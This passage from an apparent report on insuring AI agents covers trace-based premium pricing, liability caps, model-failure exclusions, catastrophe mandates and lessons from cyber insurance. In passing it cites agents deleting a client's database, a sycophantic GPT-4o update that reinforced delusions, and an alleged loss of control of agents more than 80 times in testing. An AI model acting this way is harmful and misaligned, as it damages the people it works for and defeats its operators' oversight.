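The method scores the whole task by giving 60% of the weight to the average action (0.070) and 40% to the riskiest (0.621), which makes 0.290. A standard curve converts that score into a 22.1% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is the expected loss plus 5%, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (that average is about $18,327), plus a $50 fee, for a total of $12,324.

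The full model also subtracts the deductible, caps the loss at the policy limit and removes the share the customer bears. It then reduces the expected claim if the log would make it hard to prove that the agent was responsible. A company with poor logs could therefore get a lower premium, even if its agent were no safer, because its insurer would pay fewer of its claims.

The example helps readers follow the calculation, but its premium isn't realistic. The company would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one ten-step task. If it updated its database once a week, it would pay about $641,000 a year. The method also starts every task with a 4.7% chance of a loss, which comes to about $1,400 in this example before the agent has changed anything.

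### Pricing error and the synthetic customers

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. When they charged every customer of the same product the same premium, the average gap between the premium and the expected loss was $17,700. The gap fell by about 97%, to $569, when they based premiums on the traces and customer details.

The flat price also made safer customers subsidise riskier ones. Low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, while some financial customers paid up to $55,000 too little. In the simulation, the low-risk customers left and the flat premium rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest ones.

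This result depends heavily on how the researchers made the data. They gave each simulated task a hidden chance of failure, then used it to generate both the agent's actions and the correct price, so the actions were bound to be informative about the price. The experiment shows that the method can recover a strong signal when one exists, but real logs may be much less useful for predicting future losses.

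The researchers also used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of AI agents' work, mostly on coding tasks. They fitted their prices to three of four customer types and tested them on the remaining one. The error fell by 69% for financial customers and by at least 93% for each of the other types. But there were only 41 financial traces, and the researchers used their own rules to assign a loss to every trace. Their prices were based on the same rules, which gave them an advantage in predicting those losses.

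### The 72% cut in tail loss

Xu and colleagues found that accurate premiums did not reduce losses, since a premium only changes who pays for them. On the 1,000 real traces, losses fell only when they added a rule for stopping the agent. The rule sends a task to an engineer for review, or moves it to an isolated test system, when the expected saving is greater than the cost. They assumed that an engineer's review costs $80.

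The rule intervened in 18.8% of tasks and reduced tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks, by 72% to $3,069. Stopping every task that used a dangerous kind of tool affected more tasks, 25.7%, but left a higher tail loss of $5,018. A panel of AI reviewers did about as well as the rule but intervened in 51.3% of tasks.

The researchers calculated the 72% saving from completed logs, using their own assumptions about how well an intervention works, and did not stop any agents during the experiment. The saving would be far smaller if human reviewers did as badly as the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. An isolated test system might do better, since it doesn't depend on someone noticing the danger.

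### Weak predictions and invented dollars

Before assigning any dollar losses, Xu and colleagues checked whether their scores could predict which of 5,000 real coding tasks would fail. Given one failed task and one successful task chosen at random, the scores rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.637), compared with 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the sequence of commands reached an AUC of 0.676, so the weak result isn't only due to the simple scoring.

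The single risk score for the whole task (0.290 in the database example) reached only 0.548 by itself. Putting the score through the curve can't improve that result, because the tasks stay in the same order. The model that reached 0.637 must therefore use more information than the one score that sets the chance of loss in the worked example.

Failing a task is also different from causing an insured loss. A coding agent that gives up without changing anything has failed, but nobody will make a claim. The booking agent completed its import, so a study of this kind could count its run as a success despite the deletion.

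The researchers calculated dollar losses from rules rather than insurance claims, assuming, for example, that a typical software company had $35,000 of assets exposed and a financial company $250,000. They compared the general scale of their losses with 31 public cases, ranging from Air Canada's chatbot to a cyberattack on the health payments company Change Healthcare that was projected to cost $2.3 billion. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable to someone reading the logs. But reviewers fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the review doesn't confirm the amounts and that their figures aren't final insurance rates.

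The study also shows that an insurer could price individual customers well and still lose money. With the 30% charge for severe losses used in the database example, premiums covered claims and expenses in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising the charge to 100% increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The simulations left out the insurer's capital and any reinsurance, which would normally help it survive a bad year.

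Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, such as updating databases with fixed permissions. An insurer needs more examples as the number of possible actions grows, and fewer when traces differ greatly between customers of the same product. A general-purpose agent can do so many things that its past tasks may be of little use in predicting the next one. The booking operator might get a better price by using one agent for imports and another for emails than by giving one agent access to everything.

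### Discounts on record

Insurers in older markets charge customers less when they take better precautions. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. These are maximums, so most customers probably see smaller differences.

| Market | Precautions that affect the premium | Documented difference |
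|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Findings of engineering safety reports | Up to about 40% |
| Cyber | Multi-factor authentication, detection software, good backups | Up to 25% |
| AI agents | Testing, monitoring, approval gates | No published figure found |

The closest thing to a discount for agents is Kvist's prediction, in Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025), that agents which pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less for cars with airbags. Kvist didn't give a figure. Insurers may already negotiate such discounts in private, but a developer deciding whether to spend $500,000 on testing can't factor in a discount it doesn't know about.

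A 25% discount might also be too small. On a $100,000 premium, it would save the booking operator $25,000, but the operator needed at least $28,000 to make monitoring worthwhile. A 40% discount would be enough, but nuclear insurers can send engineers to a small number of very expensive sites, while an agent insurer may have thousands of customers whose premiums wouldn't cover a similar inspection.

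There is better evidence that *terms* respond to precautions. Armilla's reviews, Cowbell's cover for skipped approvals and, according to Hinton, Harbor's planned monitoring all tie insurance to how a company manages its agents. These arrangements could encourage care without a discount, because a company that refuses the conditions might get less cover or none. But once a company has met them, it has little financial reason to do more unless doing so would lower its premium.

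### Evidence that would settle the question

Filed rates would be the clearest evidence of a discount. Many US states require admitted insurers to file their rates. If a filing gave a 15% credit for requiring approval before an agent deletes data, anyone could read it and compare the credit with the cost of the precaution. But standalone AI policies are mostly sold outside the admitted market, so the first filed credits may appear in AI endorsements to ordinary business policies.

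With the client's permission, a broker could get an answer sooner by sending several insurers two applications that differ in only one planned precaution. If the quotes were $100,000 without monitoring and $99,000 with it, the insurers would be asking about monitoring but hardly rewarding it. The broker would have to tell the insurers that both versions were proposals, so that neither application was false.

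Neither method would show whether the discounts were deserved. For that, an insurer would need to record each customer's test scores and precautions at the start of a policy and compare them with its later losses. If monitoring cut the yearly chance of a loss from 4% to 2%, a one-year study would need roughly 1,100 operators with monitoring and 1,100 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to account for the possibility that companies that buy monitoring are more careful in other ways.

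Few insurers are likely to have that many similar customers yet, so they would probably have to pool their data. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect the number of AI policies, the premiums paid and the share of premiums spent on claims. Those figures would show whether insurers were charging enough overall. Regulators could see whether safer operators paid less and had fewer losses only if the data also separated customers by the precautions they took.

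## Does the cost reach the companies that train the models?

Only the model provider can retrain a faulty model. How much it gains from doing so depends partly on how much of each loss it pays. In the booking example, two contracts separate the provider from the operator that owes the hotels money, and either can keep most of the cost from reaching the provider.

### Two contracts between the loss and the model

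Suppose a fault in the model caused the deletion, and the hotels' claim and the repairs come to $2 million. The operator pays its $100,000 retention and its insurer pays $1.9 million. The insurer can then pursue the agent's developer by subrogation, which means it takes over the operator's rights against the developer. It therefore can't recover more than the operator's contract with the developer allows.

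Business software contracts commonly contain three clauses that matter here:

- A *disclaimer of consequential damages* rules out losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as lost profits. Xu and colleagues say that AI providers often use one. The developer would argue that it covers the hotels' lost bookings, which would leave little more than the cost of rebuilding the data.
- A *liability cap* limits the total that one company can owe the other, often to the fees paid over the previous 12 months.
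- An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other company's liability for a particular kind of claim. AI vendors have offered indemnities against copyright claims, which wouldn't help an operator that deleted its client's data. Customers often have to give the vendor an indemnity too, for claims that arise from how they use the product.

In an invented example, the operator pays the developer $60,000 a year, and the developer pays the provider $20,000 of that to use the model. The developer has 100 customers like this one. Both contracts cap liability at one year's fees.

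| Event | Total loss | Most the developer owes its customers | Most the provider owes the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's agent deletes its data | $2 million | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| The same fault hits all 100 operators | $200 million | $6 million | $2 million |

After a single deletion, the provider owes at most 3% of the loss. Its $2 million cap makes no difference, because the developer can claim only the $60,000 it has lost. If the fault affects everyone, the provider owes at most 1%. The developer then has to pay the other $4 million itself, and if it goes bankrupt, the operators and their insurers will collect even less.

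The real amounts would probably be lower. The insurer has to prove that the developer broke the contract or was at fault, and few insurers would spend $100,000 on lawyers to recover $60,000. The operator may also have agreed to a *waiver of subrogation*, which stops its insurer from pursuing the developer. But large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, and many US courts won't enforce a cap in a case of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

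Providers have a reasonable argument for these limits. If model faults gave each operator a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million loss, full liability would cost the provider an expected $20,000 a year per operator, which is all it earns from that operator's use. The provider would have to roughly double its price, even for customers that use the same model to summarise meetings. An insurer that knows what each operator does with its agent can charge more fairly for the difference in risk.

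The caps don't bind people who never signed the contracts. The hotels could sue the provider directly, but many US courts wouldn't let them recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. The guest injured when an agent turned off a hotel's heating would have a better chance. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive doesn't let manufacturers limit by contract what they owe an injured person, and it covers makers of defective components, which could include models. It is therefore easier to hold the provider liable for an injury than for a deleted database.

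### Why insurers want to exclude model failures

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, such as hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. Their main reason is accumulation risk, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together hold more than 80% of the enterprise market. They compare this to existing exclusions for losses when a policyholder's supplier shuts down.

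A provider can change its customers' risks even if they do nothing. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the update about a week later because many users found it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A provider can also retire a model that many businesses rely on, and they may all have to move to a replacement they haven't tested.

Trout and colleagues give some reasons to expect less damage. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a second provider as a backup. Frequent updates may also remove a hidden flaw before long. But a backup provider helps mainly with outages. An agent that is about to delete the wrong table usually seems to be working normally, so nothing would prompt the developer to switch.

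Insurers that exclude model failures would still face some accumulation risk. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents depend on, and many agents use the same tools and protocols. One court ruling could also make thousands of companies liable for something nobody had considered negligent.

### Why selling more policies doesn't help

An insurer normally reduces its uncertainty by selling more policies, because good and bad luck average out. Xu and colleagues give a formula for what happens when one failure can affect every policy. In their model, each year is either normal or has a shared failure, which happens with probability *q*. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches:

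**q × (1 − q) × (expected loss in a shared failure − expected loss in a normal year)²**

The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula. If there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that adds $1 million to each policy's expected loss, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($1 million)². Its square root, the standard deviation, is about $99,500. The table compares this with a portfolio in which each policy has a separate 1% chance of a $1 million loss. The expected cost is $10,000 per policy in both cases.

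| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, separate losses | Standard deviation of the average loss, shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,500 | $99,500 |
| 100 | $9,950 | $99,500 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $99,500 |

Spreading customers across providers helps a little. If an insurer's customers were divided equally among three providers, each with its own 1% chance of a shared failure, the standard deviation would fall to about $57,400. Selling more policies still wouldn't reduce it.

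The example is severe because it assumes that a model failure costs every policyholder $1 million on average. A bad update might instead cause a $1 million loss at one customer in 20, which would add an average of $50,000 per policy. The problem would then be much smaller, but the standard deviation would be about $5,000, still ten times the expected cost of $500.

Many model faults cause steady losses rather than sudden shocks. If a model has always deleted the wrong table in 1 of every 250,000 imports, its users will suffer deletions at different times, and an insurer with enough policies can predict the total fairly well. Excluding every hallucination removes coverage for these ordinary, insurable losses as well as for the dangerous shocks.

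An insurer could target the danger more precisely by covering model failures but capping its total payout across all customers for any single failure. It would then need to define a single failure. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify, for example, whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as one loss.

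Whether repeated mistakes count as one loss or several can also matter to a single policyholder. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake 20 times, costing its operator $50,000 each time, and the policy has a $100,000 retention for each loss. The insurer pays nothing if the mistakes are separate losses, but $900,000 if they are one loss.

### What the exclusion does to incentives

If the booking operator's policy excludes model failures, the operator bears the whole $2 million when the model is at fault. It can reduce the damage by keeping a separate backup and limiting the agent's permissions, so the exclusion gives it a reason to do both. But it can't fix the model, and once it has taken every sensible precaution, it can't do much more to avoid the loss.

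An insurer that excludes losses caused by AI agents has less reason to care which model its customers use. Suppose one provider's model deletes the wrong data half as often as another's. An insurer that covered those deletions would gain by offering lower premiums to users of the safer model, which would help that model's provider win customers. Without that coverage, the insurer has no reason to offer the discount or pay for the tests that would justify it.

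The exclusion also makes the provider less likely to face a claim. An insurer that hasn't paid for a loss has nothing to recover, so the operator would have to sue by itself. In the example it could recover at most $60,000, and hardly any operator would find that worth a lawsuit.

Claims would probably become more contentious too, because an insurer with this exclusion saves money whenever it can attribute a loss to the model. Working out how far the model or the operator caused the loss can require detailed logs and expensive reruns. Trout and colleagues accept that without such evidence the exclusion is effectively unenforceable and would only move the uncertainty from the policy's wording to the claims process.

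Providers have other reasons to prevent these losses. Trout argues in the 2025 article on regulation by insurance that competition pushes AI companies to fix faults that hurt their customers, because unreliable models are harder to sell. A provider whose model became known for deleting databases would lose business even if it never paid a claim. Competitive pressure works best for frequent, visible faults. It works less well for rare faults that customers can't detect when they choose a model, and hardly at all when the people harmed aren't customers.

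### The model companies' own insurance

According to Trout, developers of advanced models typically rely on technology E&O, general liability and cyber insurance, and practically need general liability and cyber insurance to do business with large companies. Insurance brokers generally expect the developers' policies and those of the developers' customers to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far. The spread of AI exclusions could change this quickly.

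There is less public information about particular companies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 150 losses as large as the booking operator's. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large lawsuits.

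Some technology companies insure themselves through a *captive*, an insurance company they own. Alphabet and Microsoft have both used captives. Any claim comes out of the parent company's money, so the parent still has a reason to avoid losses. But a captive doesn't bring in an outside insurer that could demand better precautions or refuse to cover a dangerous project.

Developers have little insurance of any kind for catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit the payment for each claim, so a developer whose model helped cause a regional blackout would probably pay most of the damages itself.

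### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can make a provider pay even when no contract requires it to. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, the return of any money they obtained improperly, and any profits they made from the violations.

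The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. If the court counted a million people, the total would be $5 billion.

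OpenAI can't insure these penalties, so they give it a stronger reason to contain its agents than an insured claim would. But Hugging Face wouldn't receive the penalties and would have to make its own claim to recover any costs.

A court order could matter more than the money. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had already strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

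The suit also suggests that insurers may know little about the risk. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, according to the complaint. If that is right, an insurer relying on public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

The case is at an early stage, and no ruling or settlement seems to have been reported by early December 2026. The state would still have to prove its allegations, including the California Attorney General's claim that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models.

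### Could the model companies pay for a catastrophe?

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed ways to deal with AI companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay all the damages they owe. Trout says that Weil would have insurance pay only after a company had used up its own assets. Suppose a developer with $10 billion causes $15 billion of harm. With ordinary insurance and a $100 million retention, it would pay only the first $100 million itself. Under Weil's approach it would lose all $10 billion, and the insurer would pay the remaining $5 billion. The victims would receive the same amount either way, but Weil's approach would give the developer much more reason to take care.

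Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, write that Weil would also expand punitive damages after a near miss. If an accident cost $10 million but had a 1% chance of costing $50 billion, the developer would pay $10 million in ordinary damages, although its conduct had also created an expected loss of about $500 million. Larger punitive damages would make it pay for that risk. Other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages because such damages make liability harder to insure.

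Trout once saw judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem too, but changed position after checking whether AI companies could pay a sudden $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, depending on how investors reacted. These assessments use 2025 figures, and investors have since valued both companies much more highly.

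Trout now thinks competition distorts safety decisions more. Companies are racing to win a huge market, and any company that pays for research into rare disasters shares the benefits with its competitors. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, and holding the cash wouldn't by itself make them more likely to lose it. A premium that rose when a company took more risk might affect their decisions more.

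### Trout's compulsory mutual

Trout proposes that governments require the few companies developing the most advanced models to insure against specified catastrophes. Each would need cover of around $2 billion or more. The policies couldn't exclude critical infrastructure failures, systemic failures caused by widespread use of agents, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The insurer would need a high financial rating and couldn't be the company's own captive insurer.

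Insurers are unlikely to offer this cover voluntarily. They suggested to Trout that a few might sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, or $1 million to $10 million for $2 billion of cover.

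The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they couldn't agree on one, it would force insurers to cover the risk together through a *joint underwriting association*, which would probably charge more. Trout takes both ideas from the nuclear power industry.

A mutual would give competitors a direct interest in one another's safety. If five equal members shared a $2 billion claim, each would lose $400 million, so the other four would want to know how the fifth tests its models. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. But members may not want a rival's engineers examining their unreleased models.

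Trout prefers this to a broader requirement that would make many developers and operators buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI losses. Under the broader rule, insurers would compete for customers, make little effort to study the risk in advance and wait for claims to come in. The largest companies would use their captive insurers. The narrow rule wouldn't help with a $2 million deletion, though. The booking operator would still depend on its own insurance and its contract with the developer.

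The liability rules would also affect how well a mutual worked. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A mutual that insured the whole industry could then reduce its claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which would make a developer pay for the harm from these catastrophes however careful it had been.

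Trout works for AIUC but says it didn't fund the article. Trout and colleagues also support exploring a mutual, and suggest combining it with ordinary insurance, bonds that pass some of the risk to investors, and a government promise to cover losses too large for anyone else. These additions seem necessary because a mutual with a handful of members can't spread a very large loss far, especially if the same flaw affects several of their models.

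### Objections to the mandate

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price the risk of individual AI companies, given how much insurers have struggled with cyber risk. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the experts work for AI companies. An insurer that can't set an accurate price can still refuse to cover a company that won't adopt particular safeguards. It can also base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as the size of a developer's business and the industries it serves.

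Trout accepts that such rough prices may not encourage companies to take more care. But a developer would still pay more as it expanded into riskier uses, which could slow the release of dangerous products. The mandate would then work partly as a tax on growth and depend on safety conditions to reward better practices.

Another objection is that insurers would lobby to limit the liability they have to cover. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people push in the other direction, that courts often award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of major US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from the insurance lobby. That history concerns ordinary insurers, but the owners of an AI mutual would be some of the world's most powerful technology companies, which would also have their own reasons to limit their liability.

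The mandate could also give governments an excuse not to regulate AI or hire their own experts. Trout calls this concern well founded and doesn't claim to settle it, but argues that private rules can work alongside public ones. On this argument, the threat of government action gives an industry a reason to enforce its own standards, and insurers sometimes develop safety measures that governments later require. However, the threat is credible only if the government knows enough to act on it. The mandate would help keep the threat credible if it also required the mutual to share its incident reports and test results with regulators.

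## Does insurance reduce harm? The sceptics and the record in other industries

Trout's mutual and premiums based on care both rely on insurers to make their customers safer. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether insurers do this, and most of their evidence comes from older kinds of insurance.

### What went wrong in cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that it did little to improve security, and they expect the same from AI insurance.

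Cyber insurers didn't know how often ransomware struck or what it cost, because companies rarely had to report incidents other than breaches of personal data. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. AI losses can be just as easy to hide, since an operator whose agent pays the wrong supplier has little reason to tell anyone.

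Insurers also had trouble judging their customers' security. Most relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would have caught this, but brokers and customers wanted a quick application, and an insurer that insisted on an inspection could lose the sale to one that didn't. Most insurers therefore based their prices on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

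Even insurers that wanted to require better precautions had little evidence about which ones worked. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers will know even less. They warn that these insurers may require symbolic safeguards, which help a company in court without making its AI any safer. An approval screen that employees click through without reading would be an example.

Schwarcz and Wolff do think insurers could price some AI risks, such as crashes involving self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to analyse. But their list of difficult risks includes agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money incorrectly.

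Sceptics also make a broader objection, that even insurers with good data may not reduce harm. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz use the term "regulation thesis" for the claim that insurers reduce harm below what it would be without insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites them for examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, and encouraged box-ticking. Sceptics also point to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people and firms to take less care. Trout sums up their view of insurers' safety rules as a "Band-Aid" for a problem that insurance created.

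### Legal privilege and lost lessons

After a serious cyberattack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. In the US, a company can often refuse to hand over a report that its lawyer commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit. This protection, known as *legal privilege*, is easier to defend if few people have seen the report and its only purpose is legal advice.

Schwarcz and Wolff say these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place when an attack happened. Insurers then can't learn from their own claims which safeguards work. Trout disagrees with them about much else but reports the same problem. He adds that some lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

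In the booking example, an investigator might discover that the agent had deleted smaller tables before and that its approval screen labelled the deletion "clean-up". The operator needs both facts to prevent another deletion, and the insurer could use them to warn its other customers. But the hotels' lawyers could use the earlier deletions to show that the operator was negligent. The operator's lawyer might therefore ask for a spoken briefing rather than a written report, and the insurer would then have a record of a $2 million data loss but not of its cause.

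The insurer may gain from this silence. If a written report raised the hotels' chance of winning a $1.9 million claim from 50% to 70%, the insurer's expected payout would rise by $380,000. The lesson might save more than that across the market, but most of the savings would go to other insurers and their customers.

Both sides of the debate favour laws that require companies to disclose incidents. Trout says breach notification laws made it harder for companies to hide damaging facts, so they and their insurers put more effort into preventing harm. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) suggests that better disclosure could let insurers price more kinds of AI risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires reports from large AI companies, but it wouldn't make a small booking company report a deletion.

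### When loss prevention outweighs moral hazard

Supporters of the regulation thesis point to insurers' knowledge and financial incentives. In a Cato Institute article based on their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that good safety rules require information that governments generally have no advantage in getting. An insurer also loses money when it misjudges a risk, while regulators aren't paid according to their results. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways an insurer can act like a regulator, including pricing, policy wording, advice on preventing losses, and research.

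Car insurance is one of the supporters' best examples. US insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings, and manufacturers redesign their cars to score better. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999. They attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted.

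Trout (2025) accepts that insurance can both prevent losses and make customers careless, an effect known as moral hazard, and asks which effect is larger. Insurance has a *net regulatory effect* only if the insurer's efforts prevent more losses than moral hazard causes. The example below uses invented figures to apply this test to the booking operator.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a $2 million loss |
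|---|---|
| No insurance | 4% |
| Insurance without safety conditions | 5% |
| Insurance with a questionnaire | 4.5% |
| Insurance with monitoring that the insurer checks | 3% |

The questionnaire prevents some losses, and an insurer that compared its customers' losses before and after introducing it would report an improvement. But the operator is still more likely to have an accident than it was without insurance. Only the policy with checked monitoring passes Trout's test.

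Insurers can improve care only if something was already keeping it too low. Trout's possible causes include companies being judgment-proof (unable to pay for the harm they cause), competition, overconfidence and the expectation of a government bailout. An insurer can do little to improve a solvent operator that already buys the right amount of monitoring. Trout cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can help when companies couldn't pay for their accidents.

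Cyber insurance can also cause harm by encouraging criminals. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers' ransom payments help hackers fund more frequent and sophisticated attacks. Insurers of AI agents may largely avoid this problem, because accidents such as a mistaken deletion involve no attacker, but it could still arise when criminals trick an agent into sending them money.

### Everyday losses and catastrophes

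Trout expects insurance to have less effect on *product accidents*, in which a company harms its own customers. Competition already pushes such a company to take care, because it could lose customers even if it is insured. This limits moral hazard, and an insurer's safety rules add less to what customers already demand. Trout says research on liability is consistent with this, since greater liability has sometimes had little or no effect on product safety.

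Competition does little to protect the victims of a catastrophe that mainly hurts strangers, and young companies tend to neglect disasters that have never happened. An insurer that would have to pay for one has a strong reason to study the danger and inspect its customers.

Nuclear insurers seem to have estimated risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. A government report from the 1970s had put the figure at once in 20,000. When researchers reviewed the accident record in 1992, the insurers' estimate proved more accurate. But Trout also finds that insurers do badly with dangers they haven't considered. Before September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

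Most everyday agent losses are closer to small product accidents. The booking operator is the developer's customer, and the hotels are the operator's customers. Trout's argument implies that insurance would mostly spread the cost of these losses and have only a modest effect on how often they happen.

This argument is weaker for rare faults, which customers can't see when they choose an agent. Trout thinks insurers could help by certifying products, backing warranties and paying for safety research that benefits a whole industry.

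### The best and worst cyber insurers

A *loss ratio* is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. Trout says insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. Cyber insurers have mostly stayed profitable, and their loss ratio averaged 32.4% in 2017 despite the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks. They charged enough overall, but an insurer can be profitable without preventing any attacks. Trout acknowledges that cyber profits also reflect extensive exclusions and sublimits, and are weak evidence of whether each customer pays the right price.

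Trout and colleagues look for stronger evidence in the differences between insurers, using figures from 2018 to 2024 for the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups was 53 percentage points in 2019 and widened to 74 in 2020, as ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that selecting customers carefully, requiring security controls and advising on how to prevent losses all helped the best insurers.

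Luck could account for much of this gap. The best quarter is defined as the insurers with the lowest loss ratios, so it would beat the market even if all 20 insurers were equally good. If they were, and each one's loss ratio varied by chance with a standard deviation of 22 points, the gap between the best five and the worst five in a year would still average about 53 points. A 22-point change isn't large for a small insurer. If it collects $20 million in premiums, one $5 million claim adds 25 points to its loss ratio.

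The wider gap in 2020 doesn't clearly show better discipline either. If claims had risen by 40% at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74. The evidence for discipline would be stronger if the same insurers had led the market every year. Trout and colleagues mention that Corvus and Beazley, two specialists that offer extensive security services, have reported similarly low loss ratios, which is some evidence that skill matters.

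An insurer can also reduce its loss ratio without making anyone safer. Suppose two insurers with identical customers each pay $5 million in claims. If one collects $10 million in premiums and the other $12.5 million, their loss ratios are 50% and 40%, although their customers suffered the same harm. Excluding more losses or turning away risky companies would also lower the ratio. A rejected company can still suffer an attack, but the loss won't appear in that insurer's figures.

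The two sides also disagree about why claims surged. Trout blames the pandemic, when employees moved to remote work faster than companies could secure their systems. Schwarcz and Wolff treat the surge as proof that insurers couldn't predict ransomware. A survey by BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, gives Schwarcz and Wolff's explanation some support. The surveyed insurers' gross loss ratio rose from 31.1% in 2018 to 68.3% in 2019, before the pandemic began, though results varied widely between insurers.

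### The German comparison

Trout and colleagues also cite what they describe as a survey of German businesses, in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The same numbers appear in *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. The report attributes the numbers only to "insurance industry figures".

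The "resilience gap of more than 3:1" in Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) compares percentage increases in losses, which can make the difference look larger than it is. Insured companies' losses rose by 70%, to 1.7 times their earlier level, while losses across the economy rose by 250%, to 3.5 times theirs. Losses across the economy therefore grew to about twice the level they would have reached at the insured companies' rate.

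The two figures may also measure different things. If the insured figure counts claims, it leaves out any harm the policies didn't cover. Suppose a company's yearly loss rises from €1 million to €3.5 million, and its policy pays at most €1.7 million. Its claims rise by 70% while its losses rise by 250%, which matches the published comparison. Limits and exclusions can matter this much in practice. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach.

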